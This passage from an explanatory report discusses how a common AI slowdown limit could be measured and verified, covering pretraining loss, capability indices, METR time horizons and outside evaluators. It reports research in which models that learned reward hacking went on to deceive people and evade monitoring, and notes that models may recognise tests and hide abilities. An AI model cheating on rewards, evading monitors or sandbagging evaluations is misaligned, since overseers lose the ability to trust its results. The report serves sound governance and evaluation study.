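- **Choice of text.** A model trained mostly on code would do better on a text made up of code.
- **Leaks.** A model that has seen the text in training can remember it instead of predicting it. The text would have to be secret or newly written, and an organisation that replaced it would have to test some of the same models on both versions to connect the old scale to the new one.
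- **Test conditions.** A token is easier to predict when the model can see more of the preceding text, so the rule would also have to fix how much it sees.
- **Later training.** A shared text cannot show what a model learns after pretraining.

There is some evidence that the choice of text matters less than one might fear. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested open-weight models on three mixtures of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material), all newer than the models' training data. Results correlated strongly across the mixtures, and his main finding was much the same with each, but results on individual datasets agreed less well. A shared text should therefore be a broad mixture, and OpenAI's codebase would probably be too narrow even if the company were willing to share it.

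### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's data and published Anthropic's own curve on 4 December. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he finds three drawbacks to using it as a limit. Faisal summarizes Kaplan's answer as saying that the brake "would not work", but Kaplan made the weaker claim that a complete system would need to mitigate the drawbacks.

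He objects mainly that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of what models can do. To show this, he compares OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index. The figures below appear in *開発の歩みを測る物差しに、事前学習の損失だけでは足りない* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
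| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss but scored 22 points apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the same scores and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5, which scored 137, and allowed o3, which scored 149. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

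The scores depend on Anthropic's version of the index. Epoch AI, which publishes the original, gives o3 a score of 147.06. The two-point difference between the versions is small compared with the 22-point gap.

A reasonable reply to the GPT-4.5 comparison is that OpenAI had trained o3 extensively to reason and had not done the same with GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5's lower loss may have correctly indicated that it was the better starting point, and the same reasoning training might have taken it past o3. On this view, loss measures a model's potential, which a regulator would want to know. But a regulator would also want to know what the finished model can do, and the comparison still shows that loss is not a reliable measure of that.

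Kaplan also objects that developers can shift the number by changing how they arrange training or format the test. This would be awkward even if every developer were honest, because they routinely change these things for good reasons.

His third objection is that if a limit on loss kept developers from improving pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make progress. The Chinese writer 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, explains the danger with Anthropic research from November 2025. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring, even in situations they had not encountered in training. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for a high score however the model gets it, so it is likelier than pretraining to teach a model to cheat.

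This is the most serious of the three objections because it suggests that a limit could make matters worse, not just fail to help. How serious it is depends on how far reinforcement learning can go without better pretraining. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's October 2025 article, Ord argued that reinforcement learning is extremely inefficient. Pretraining gives a model up to about 3 bits of information for each token it processes. In reinforcement learning on long tasks, the model may generate 10,000 tokens or more before it learns one bit, namely whether it succeeded. Ord concluded that reinforcement learning tends to produce deep but narrow skills, and that unexpected new abilities came mostly from pretraining.

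If Ord is right, the objection is weaker, and Pachocki has good reason to watch loss for surprises. But Ord offered the point about narrowness as a hypothesis, and noted that the value of a bit depends on what the model learns from it. The rise from 127 to 149 happened at almost constant loss, so inefficiency did not prevent large gains.

Kaplan would rather combine several measures than rely on one, and Pachocki's wording allows for "other measurements". They disagree more about how much should depend on loss than about whether to measure it.

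### How much a limit on loss would slow progress

Ivanov has tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit. He used 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from its release date and the loss of its underlying pretrained model. The release-date term estimates how much newer models improve when loss stays the same.

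Gain at fixed loss: 6.9 points per year

Gain at the open-weight frontier: 13.3 points per year

6.9 ÷ 13.3 ≈ 0.52

A limit on loss would therefore remove about half of the progress (the 95 percent confidence interval for the remaining share is 35 to 75 percent). An improvement that now takes a year would take nearly two. Ivanov calls this the most that a limit could achieve, presumably because developers would move their effort to whatever was unrestricted. He is unsure whether the result applies to OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models, and 19 models is a small sample. Still, his estimate suggests that both sides are partly right, because loss does not reflect about half of recent progress, but limiting it could still slow development substantially.

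Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, considered a simple version of the proposal. Companies would agree not to train any model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. The group favours this, though it thinks other ways of slowing down would be better. It is more worried about what reinforcement learning could do in the meantime than Ivanov's estimate might suggest. Existing pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then most likely build more capable systems despite the limit.

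They also show how easily a developer could cheat. A developer could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z by making it give every token containing a Z a probability of zero. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the model's loss on any text with a Z in it would be infinite, the worst possible score. Any auditor would notice this trick, but detecting a subtler one might require an expert to read the training code and data, or to train the model a little further to bring out abilities that the company had hidden.

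Some cases would be hard to judge even with full access. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps instead of predicting what comes next. Its loss on the standard test might then rise without any intent to cheat. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks it is surely easy to raise the loss while barely affecting the capabilities a developer cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be simple, but considers loss harder to game than most of the alternatives. Larsen and colleagues expect that people would notice the worst abuses and amend the standard.

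They worry more about an "overhang", meaning progress that developers have made but not yet used. A limit on loss stops a company from training a better model, but not from finding better ways to train one. Suppose that during a one-year limit, researchers learn to reach any given loss with a third of the compute. When the limit ends, each company could train as if it had three times as many computers, and the models might jump most of the way to where they would have been without a limit. Someone could also steal the unused methods and use them without observing any limit.

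Larsen and colleagues answer that almost every way of slowing AI down has this problem. An overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the delay did good. Developers could also lift the limit gradually, or never lift it completely. A year spent improving monitoring would be useful even if a jump followed. But Stein-Perlman points out that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and without it developers couldn't tell whether they had reached Pachocki's milestone.

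They reply that missing reinforcement learning makes a limit on loss incomplete but not harmful. The limit could crowd out better rules, but they think a first working limit would more likely make others easier to add. This doesn't fully answer Kaplan, who argues that the limit would change how companies train their models. Adding a limit on reinforcement learning would answer him, but reinforcement learning has no equally simple measure.

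Their one condition for support is that a reasonable third party judge whether companies comply. Pachocki doesn't say who that third party should be. They would be much more in favour if companies also limited their research into better pretraining methods, which would reduce the overhang at its source. That would mean restricting what researchers investigate as well as what they train, and there is no way to measure the loss of an algorithm that is still only an idea.

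## Using several capability measures together

Reinforcement learning has no simple measure of its own, but testers can examine the model that comes out of it. Kaplan therefore wants developers to track several things besides pretraining loss. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, lists them:

- the model's overall capability once all its training is finished;
- its ability to evade monitoring;
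- how far AI is speeding up AI research.

Kaplan describes the aim as to "avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI systems that build their own successors when nobody can stop them. Pachocki, whose proposal Davidmanheim quotes, has a similar aim but asks for a first limit "measured by some key metric we can track across labs".

### What Anthropic would measure

The first item on Kaplan's list calls for a capability index, such as the one Anterola and colleagues use. The second calls for a different kind of test, in which testers might, for example, have one system monitor a model at work and measure how often the model does something forbidden without being caught. The result affects how far the other measures can be trusted. If a model can hide its actions from a monitor, it may also be able to hide its abilities from a tester, and a low score on the index would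 be less reassuring.

The speed of research is the hardest of the three to measure, because the answer depends on whether one counts code, people's impressions or progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, and Anthropic thinks that was somewhat high too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a third figure, from a heavily redacted METR study, that AI might be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic.

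Anthropic had proposed a different set of three measurements in September, a few days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for leading developers to slow down together. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. These measurements describe a company, whereas the first two items on Kaplan's December list describe a model. Anthropic published its own figures for all three measurements and expects them to change if developers coordinate.

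The best-known figure is that Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This share doesn't directly measure how much faster the company works. If the 26 percent refers to working time, Claude does its part instantly, and everything else takes as long as before, the company would need 74 percent of the time it used to and would work 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. If METR's factor of two is right, AI must also have sped up much of the work that people still lead.

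*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic included computing power partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An inspector might well be able to confirm that a company used a certain number of chips for a month. Confirming what the chips were used for is harder, because a company that wanted to look cautious could describe much of its ordinary development as safety research.

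In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) note that the simplest definition, which counts all of a company's work as improving capabilities, would meet every requirement they set. They propose a narrower one because they want companies to be able to spend computing power on safety and on giving outsiders access to models. Their definition counts doubtful cases as improving capabilities, since wrongly including harmless work does less damage than wrongly leaving out work that speeds up AI. If the exemptions for safety work and product development cause too many disputes, they would drop one or both.

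### How a capability index compares models that took different tests

Two students who sat different exams can't be compared by their marks alone, because one exam may have been harder. Exam boards deal with this by using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question on the same scale. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the idea to AI models and whole benchmarks. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and it assumes that

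expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

where s is the benchmark's steepness, or how quickly scores on it rise as models improve. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. If the model is much more able than that, its expected score approaches 100 percent, and if it is much less able, zero. The same equation can be turned around to find a model's ability from its score:

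ability = difficulty + ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ s

Epoch AI's data include a model that can link two mathematics benchmarks. GPT-5 mini, on its medium setting, has an index score of 141.96. It got 78 percent on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems, and 19 percent on the much harder FrontierMath. Assume, to keep the example short, that both benchmarks have a steepness of 0.1. Then

difficulty of OTIS Mock AIME = 141.96 − ln(0.78 ÷ 0.22) ÷ 0.1 = 129.3

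difficulty of FrontierMath = 141.96 − ln(0.19 ÷ 0.81) ÷ 0.1 = 156.5

Now take two invented models that have no test in common.

| Model | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (medium) | 78 percent | 19 percent | 142.0 |
| Model A (invented) | 60 percent | Not tested | 133.4 |
| Model B (invented) | Not tested | 30 percent | 148.0 |

Model B's raw score is half of Model A's, but its estimated ability is 14.6 points higher because its test was much harder. The two models can be compared only because a third model took both tests.

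The size of the gap depends on the assumed steepness. With a steepness of 0.2 instead of 0.1, B would still be ahead, but by 7.3 points. In practice nobody has to assume a value, because a computer estimates every ability, difficulty and steepness together by finding the combination that best reproduces all the known scores. This requires many models and benchmarks, with plenty of overlap between them.

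### What holds the scale in place

A model's ability and a benchmark's difficulty enter the equation only as a difference, so adding 50 points to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores the same. Doubling all the abilities and difficulties and halving the steepness would also leave them the same. Test results alone therefore don't determine where the scale starts or how big a point is, so somebody has to choose both.

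Epoch AI anchors its capability scale to two models, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150. Neither score has a margin of error, and the other models' scores are estimated from the data. The Celsius scale originally worked similarly, with the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100. Anyone can reproduce those points, but access to GPT-5 depends on OpenAI. If a developer withdraws an anchor model, nobody outside the company can test it on a new benchmark, and the scale has to rely on its old results.

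According to Epoch AI's FAQ, a score of 150 means nothing by itself. It shows only that a model is as far above Claude 3.5 Sonnet as GPT-5 was. In theory, a ten-point difference should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this by comparing the index to IQ: the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same amount of extra intelligence as the step from 85 to 100, because the intervals depend on the statistical model behind the scale. Unequal intervals are a bigger problem for measuring a rate of progress, like the one Anterola and colleagues want to limit, than for setting a fixed level. Points must be equal in size to show that progress has become five times as fast, whereas the order of the models is enough to show that one is above 160.

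Adding or dropping a benchmark can change the score of every model except the anchors. OpenAI's o3 scored 146.76 in one version of Epoch AI's data and 147.06 in a later one. A common limit of 147 would have allowed the same model under the first version and barred it under the second. A rule based on an index would have to specify which version applies and who may revise the index.

The margins of error are much larger than that. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score in the earlier table, 153.99, but its range ran from 151.54 to 158.38. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, so the range covers about half a year of progress. The range also extends further above the score than below it, probably because few benchmarks were hard enough to show how good the best model was. A limit would apply to the most capable models,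 which are the ones affected by this shortage of hard benchmarks.

Anthropic has its own version of the index. According to online notes on the company's model reports, under the heading *Epoch AI*, Anthropic took Epoch AI's method and added its own benchmarks. Its version uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Too few models have taken both the public and the internal tests to link the two sets firmly, so scores on Anthropic's version can't be compared directly with scores on Epoch AI's. A companion page, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, also mentions that hard benchmarks are scarce and that the index is sensitive to which benchmarks it includes.

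The two versions seem to rank o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 in opposite orders. Anthropic's version gave o3 149 and Opus 4.5 145, while Epoch AI's table has Opus 4.5 about 3 points ahead. Anthropic's two figures come from different publications, so a revision in between could account for some of the discrepancy. Still, a company whose model was over a limit on only one version would have a reason to prefer the other.

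### Measuring ability in hours of human work

METR's time horizon has a unit that people already understand. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

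chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (log₂ horizon − log₂ task length)))

This is the same equation as the one behind the index, with the model's horizon as its ability and the human time as the difficulty. Because people's working time sets the difficulty, the scale doesn't need anchor models. If a model has a horizon of eight hours and s is 0.7, it should complete 50 percent of eight-hour tasks, 67 percent of four-hour tasks and 80 percent of two-hour tasks. A horizon of a week therefore doesn't mean that a model can be trusted with a week's work, since it would fail half of week-long tasks.

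According to Anthropic, in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks that take an hour and a half, and a year after that Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that by November 2026 GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take about a work week, and that the length of task models could complete was doubling every 3.6 months.

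The curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An hour of human work is a definite quantity, but increasing task length by the same factor doesn't necessarily require the same increase in AI ability.

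The human times are uncertain as well. METR averages the attempts in which people succeeded and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is a little over four months of progress at the current rate. For a common threshold, this suggests that METR's data can support a statement about the pace of progress better than an exact limit such as 40 hours.

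### When the tests run out

A benchmark stops being useful when the best models get nearly everything right. In the index example above, with a steepness of 0.1, a rise from 50 to 51 percent adds 0.4 points to a model's estimated ability, while a rise from 98 to 99 percent adds 7 points. If a model gets nearly every question right on a 100-question benchmark, one wrongly marked answer could therefore look like half a year of progress. The index reduces the effect of such errors by combining many benchmarks, but only while enough of them are still hard.

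The time horizon has the same problem, since METR can't locate the length at which a model fails half the time without tasks that the model fails. The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an upper bound of 60. For Mythos Preview, which followed in April, METR could say only that the horizon was "at least" 16 hours and near the most it could measure without new tasks.

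Longer tasks cost more to prepare. To time two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, a tester has to pay for 3,200 hours of expert work. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will go from a working week to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months. Timing a person on one task would then take a year, during which the horizon would double three more times. Testers can estimate the times instead, but then the difficulty of the test is partly a guess.

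Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research requires, and that testers are finding it more difficult to measure those skills. In its 20 November update, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. According to Newsroom America, Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is about to join UC Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

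These results are a good reason to use more than one measure. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, which are also the easiest to put in a benchmark. An index or a time horizon built from such tasks could show enormous progress while models still chose poor research directions. A limit based on that measure and meant to prevent AI from taking over AI research would then apply too early. It might later apply too late if models' judgment improved quickly after the checkable tests had become too easy to measure further progress.

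### Arguments over weighting

The usual objection to using several measures is that the parties have to agree on how to combine them. For example, a model might reach 120 percent of the limit for overall capability, 70 percent for evading monitors and 90 percent for speeding up research.

| Rule (invented) | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 93 percent | Allowed |
| Average with weights of 60, 20 and 20 percent | 104 percent | Stopped |
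| Stop if any measure is over its limit | One is over | Stopped |
| Stop only if all measures are over their limits | Two are under | Allowed |

A developer that knew its model's results could argue for whichever rule let the model through, and each of these rules can sound reasonable.

Measures that people treat as separate checks may also share faults. When the index launched, five points on it corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, that would mean a doubling every 4.3 months, close to what METR found. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them, including the index and the time horizon. The essay that compares the index to IQ suggests that the acceleration in those two could be a shared artefact of measurement, because people choose benchmarks with current models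 in mind. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence that capabilities have accelerated.

But a single number doesn't avoid arguments of this kind. Choosing the benchmarks in an index also determines how much coding counts relative to biology, only less visibly. People can also disagree about how to interpret the same scores. METR published a chart of Anthropic's index as part of an assessment inside the company, and *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws it with different subsets of the models, such as only the public models or only the Opus models. dprkay thinks the data fit a sudden jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. METR had argued against a jump alone.

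The main argument for using several measures is that a developer can work around a single one. A company under a limit on loss could put its effort into reinforcement learning, as Kaplan fears, but its models would then score higher on the index. If a company held down its index score by training models to do badly on benchmarks, its own research would still speed up. A developer would have to get around several different measures at once, and some of them, such as the allocation of computing power, don't involve testing the model.

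That protection is strongest under a rule that stops development when any one measure is over its limit. Averaging the measures weakens it somewhat, because a company can offset a bad result on one measure with good results on the others. The stricter rule also needs no weights, which answers much of the objection. But it would produce more false alarms. If each of three independent measures had a 5 percent chance of wrongly showing a model over the limit, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. The parties would also have to agree on three limits instead of one, and Anthropic and OpenAI are already far apart on the speed of research.

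## Whether outsiders can check the result

A developer that stops at a common limit relies on its competitors to stop there too, and it can hardly rely on them if every company grades its own tests. National measurement laboratories have a milder version of this problem. The six that adopted the international yard in 1959 agreed on the length of a yard, but a Canadian manufacturer still had no way of knowing how well an Australian laboratory measured it.

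### How measurement laboratories check one another

Laboratories compare their measurements by sending round the same objects. One laboratory, called the pilot, measures them and ships them to the next, until every laboratory has reported. The pilot then calculates a reference value from all the results and publishes it alongside each laboratory's name, result and stated uncertainty.

*Gauge blocks by interferometry* (Kang, Hirai and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison among eleven laboratories in Asia and the Pacific. Korea's national laboratory was the pilot, and its own results appear in the tables with the rest. The comparison used 20 gauge blocks, from half a millimetre to half a metre long. Six laboratories measured the 18 short ones, all by interferometry, which measures length in wavelengths of light. All 108 of their results agreed with the reference values.

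The two long blocks gave more trouble. Ten laboratories measured them, and Kang and colleagues judged each result by

score = distance from the reference value ÷ (2 × uncertainty of that distance)

A score above 1 makes the result an outlier, because the laboratory is further off than its stated uncertainty can reasonably explain. These are six of the ten results for the 500-millimetre block:

| Laboratory | Distance from reference value | Uncertainty of that distance | Score |
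|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 589 nanometres too long | 197 | 1.49 |
| Sri Lanka | 417 too short | 169 | 1.23 |
| Thailand | 408 too short | 196 | 1.04 |
| Hong Kong | 275 too long | 352 | 0.39 |
| China | 167 too short | 52 | 1.60 |
| Japan | 29 too long | 32 | 0.44 |

China's laboratory came closer to the reference value than Hong Kong's, but it failed and Hong Kong's passed, because China's had claimed to be far more accurate. The comparison therefore tests how well a laboratory judges its own accuracy, as well as how accurate it is. An overconfident laboratory also pulls the reference value towards its own error, which affects every other laboratory. This value is a weighted average, and halving a laboratory's stated uncertainty quadruples its weight. Kang and colleagues removed the worst outlier, recalculated, and repeated this until the remaining results were consistent, which meant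 excluding China and Australia.

All ten laboratories use the same definition of the metre, but Australia's error was still about 1.2 parts in a million, more than half the amount by which the 1959 agreement shortened the American yard. Laboratories that share a definition still have to compare their results to show whether they agree.

Laboratory directors began signing the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) arrangement *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999) in Paris on 14 October 1999. Under it, each laboratory declares what it can measure and how accurately, and the others accept its certificates within those limits. To support its declaration, a laboratory takes part in comparisons and runs a quality system, and experts from other laboratories may visit. If it has a significant deviation that it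 can't resolve, this is noted in a public database, and the laboratory must then either withdraw the service or declare a larger uncertainty.

The arrangement is not a treaty and creates no legal obligations. It works largely by making results public. *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021), a BIPM guide, says that comparisons identify the participants and their individual results. In length comparisons, BIPM rules bar a laboratory from withdrawing or changing its result once the pilot laboratory has all the results and the last deadline has passed. By November 2026 the database covered 262 participants and 1,290 of these "key comparisons", according to BIPM's *Calibration and Measurement Capabilities*.

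The system is slow. The organisers bought the blocks in 2017 and published the results in March 2026, after a pandemic and a mistake with the customs papers. The first laboratory to receive the 400-millimetre block dented it. Both long blocks were also shrinking, by 39 and 49 nanometres a year, so the reference value had to depend on the date.

An AI model would be a better travelling object in some ways. If its developer shares the weights, every tester can have an identical copy on the same day, and handling won't damage it. But the result would be of little interest nine years later.

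### Joint tests by government institutes

The nearest AI equivalent is a series of joint tests by government AI institutes. The first, in November 2024, used Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 405B and covered academic knowledge, made-up answers and several languages. According to a document published by NIST, the institutes ran the model on two testing platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, partly to find out how to make such tools work together. The first lesson the International Network of AI Safety Institutes drew was that "small methodological differences can have a large impact".

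Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second test, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) presented in Paris that February. It examined whether results change with the language of the test, and how AI systems compare with people at marking answers. Marking matters because it is often automated, and two institutes using different automatic judges could give the same answer different marks.

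The third joint testing exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Institutes split the work. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

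In English, the agents behaved safely in about 40 percent of tests. The best rate in any language was about 57 percent for one model and 35 percent for the other. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) refers to them in its summary as Model A and Model B. In an earlier exercise that tested conversations instead of agents, the best rate was about 99 percent. UK AISI warns that the datasets were small and that the two exercises used different models and topics, so the lower rates are only a rough indication that agents are harder to make safe.

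These exercises have a different aim from the gauge-block comparison. The network wrote that the findings of its first test concerned method and process "rather than the output of the testing itself". That is a sensible way to begin, but it doesn't tell an outsider which institute to believe. An outsider could judge that only if several institutes ran the same task on the same named model and each published its score and uncertainty under its own name. The institutes wouldn't need to know the right score in advance, just as Kang and colleagues didn't know the right lengths and took the average of what the laboratories reported.

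In April 2026, UK AISI ran GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on the same simulated cyber attack, which allowed readers to compare two companies' models. But when only one laboratory runs a test, nobody can tell how much of each result is due to the laboratory. The difference between the models, about two successes in ten for one and six in ten for the other, would be much more convincing if a second institute repeated the test and got similar results.

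### Why honest testers get different scores

The laboratories used three different methods on the long gauge blocks and could compare their results because they were all measuring the same length. AI testers who change their method may be measuring something else. METR found that elicitation sometimes matters more than the version of the model, and this applies to outsiders as much as to developers.

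The number of attempts is a simple example. Suppose that GPT-5.5's true success rate on the simulated attack was 20 percent and that three testers had allowed it one, three and ten attempts. Their chances of seeing at least one complete attack would have been:

One attempt: 20 percent

Three attempts: 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49 percent

Ten attempts: 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 percent

The first tester would probably have reported that the model couldn't do it, and the third that it could. Neither would have made a mistake, because ten attempts are realistic if an attacker can keep trying, and one is realistic if the first failure alerts the target.

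To make comparisons fairer, the Frontier Model Forum recommends using the same prompts for each model, asking questions in more than one wording, removing questions that were in the training data, and separating what a model can't do from what it refuses to do. It also describes a shortcut, in which a developer shows that a new model scores consistently lower than an older one the developer has already judged safe. This resembles calibration against a known standard. To repeat the comparison, an outsider would need versions of both models that don't refuse, and the developer's test set-up.

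Outsiders usually have fewer resources and less time for elicitation than the developer. Since weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is, an outsider's low score is weak evidence about whether the developer's result is right. But if an institute with a small budget gets a model to do something that its developer reported it couldn't do, the developer's test was too weak. Outside tests are therefore better at catching a developer that understates its model's ability than one that overstates it. This is useful because a company close to a common limit would be tempted to understate.

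A harder problem is that a model, unlike a gauge block, may recognise a test and behave differently, for example by being more careful than usual or not showing everything it can do. In April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum said developers might increasingly need to consider abilities that could undermine a test. Pachocki now expects models to become more aware of testing as their losses fall.

Repeating the test elsewhere may not expose a misleading result. If a model recognises the test in both London and Singapore, the two institutes will get the same misleading score, and their agreement will look reassuring. An outsider would do better to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary work. But the records of that work belong to the developer, and the most capable models may be used only inside the company.

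### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outsiders now have access to such records. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor whose access inside a developer is close to that of the developer's own staff. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had this kind of access, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

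METR had by then nearly finished its first assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team also saw benchmark results for unreleased models, staffing figures, employee surveys and data on training compute. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models.

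METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the capability index, and the estimate depended a good deal on how METR analysed it.

| Analysis | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
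| Range across other reasonable choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

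Anterola and colleagues had already estimated Anthropic's acceleration at 2.7, using published scores on the same index. Together, the two estimates are like an unplanned version of sending a gauge block to two laboratories. The earlier estimate lies within METR's interval, so the two don't really conflict. They differ because Anterola and colleagues compared just two recent models with a trend based on two older ones. Both estimates are well below the fivefold acceleration that Anterola and colleagues propose as a common threshold, so outsiders with and without inside access would agree that Anthropic hadn't reached it. They would disagree about whether Anthropic had reached its own threshold, a doubling, because Anterola and colleagues' estimate is above 2 and METR's is just below.

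Readers can't check METR's reasoning in full. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and said it was removing what "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say whether a finding depended on redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

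Anthropic's reason for withholding the evidence is respectable, since a report meant to help slow a race shouldn't help competitors speed up. But the evidence is also commercially valuable, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. A measurement laboratory has no such excuse for hiding a bad result, because the length of a steel block is not a trade secret.

Even so, readers are better off than when they had to trust Anthropic's account of itself, because they can now rely on METR, which Anthropic didn't pay. The remaining weakness is that no second evaluator has checked METR's work, whereas Korea's laboratory had to publish its own measurements alongside everyone else's. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently.

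METR's work has shown why inside access matters. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version. The central estimate there was just under 2, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

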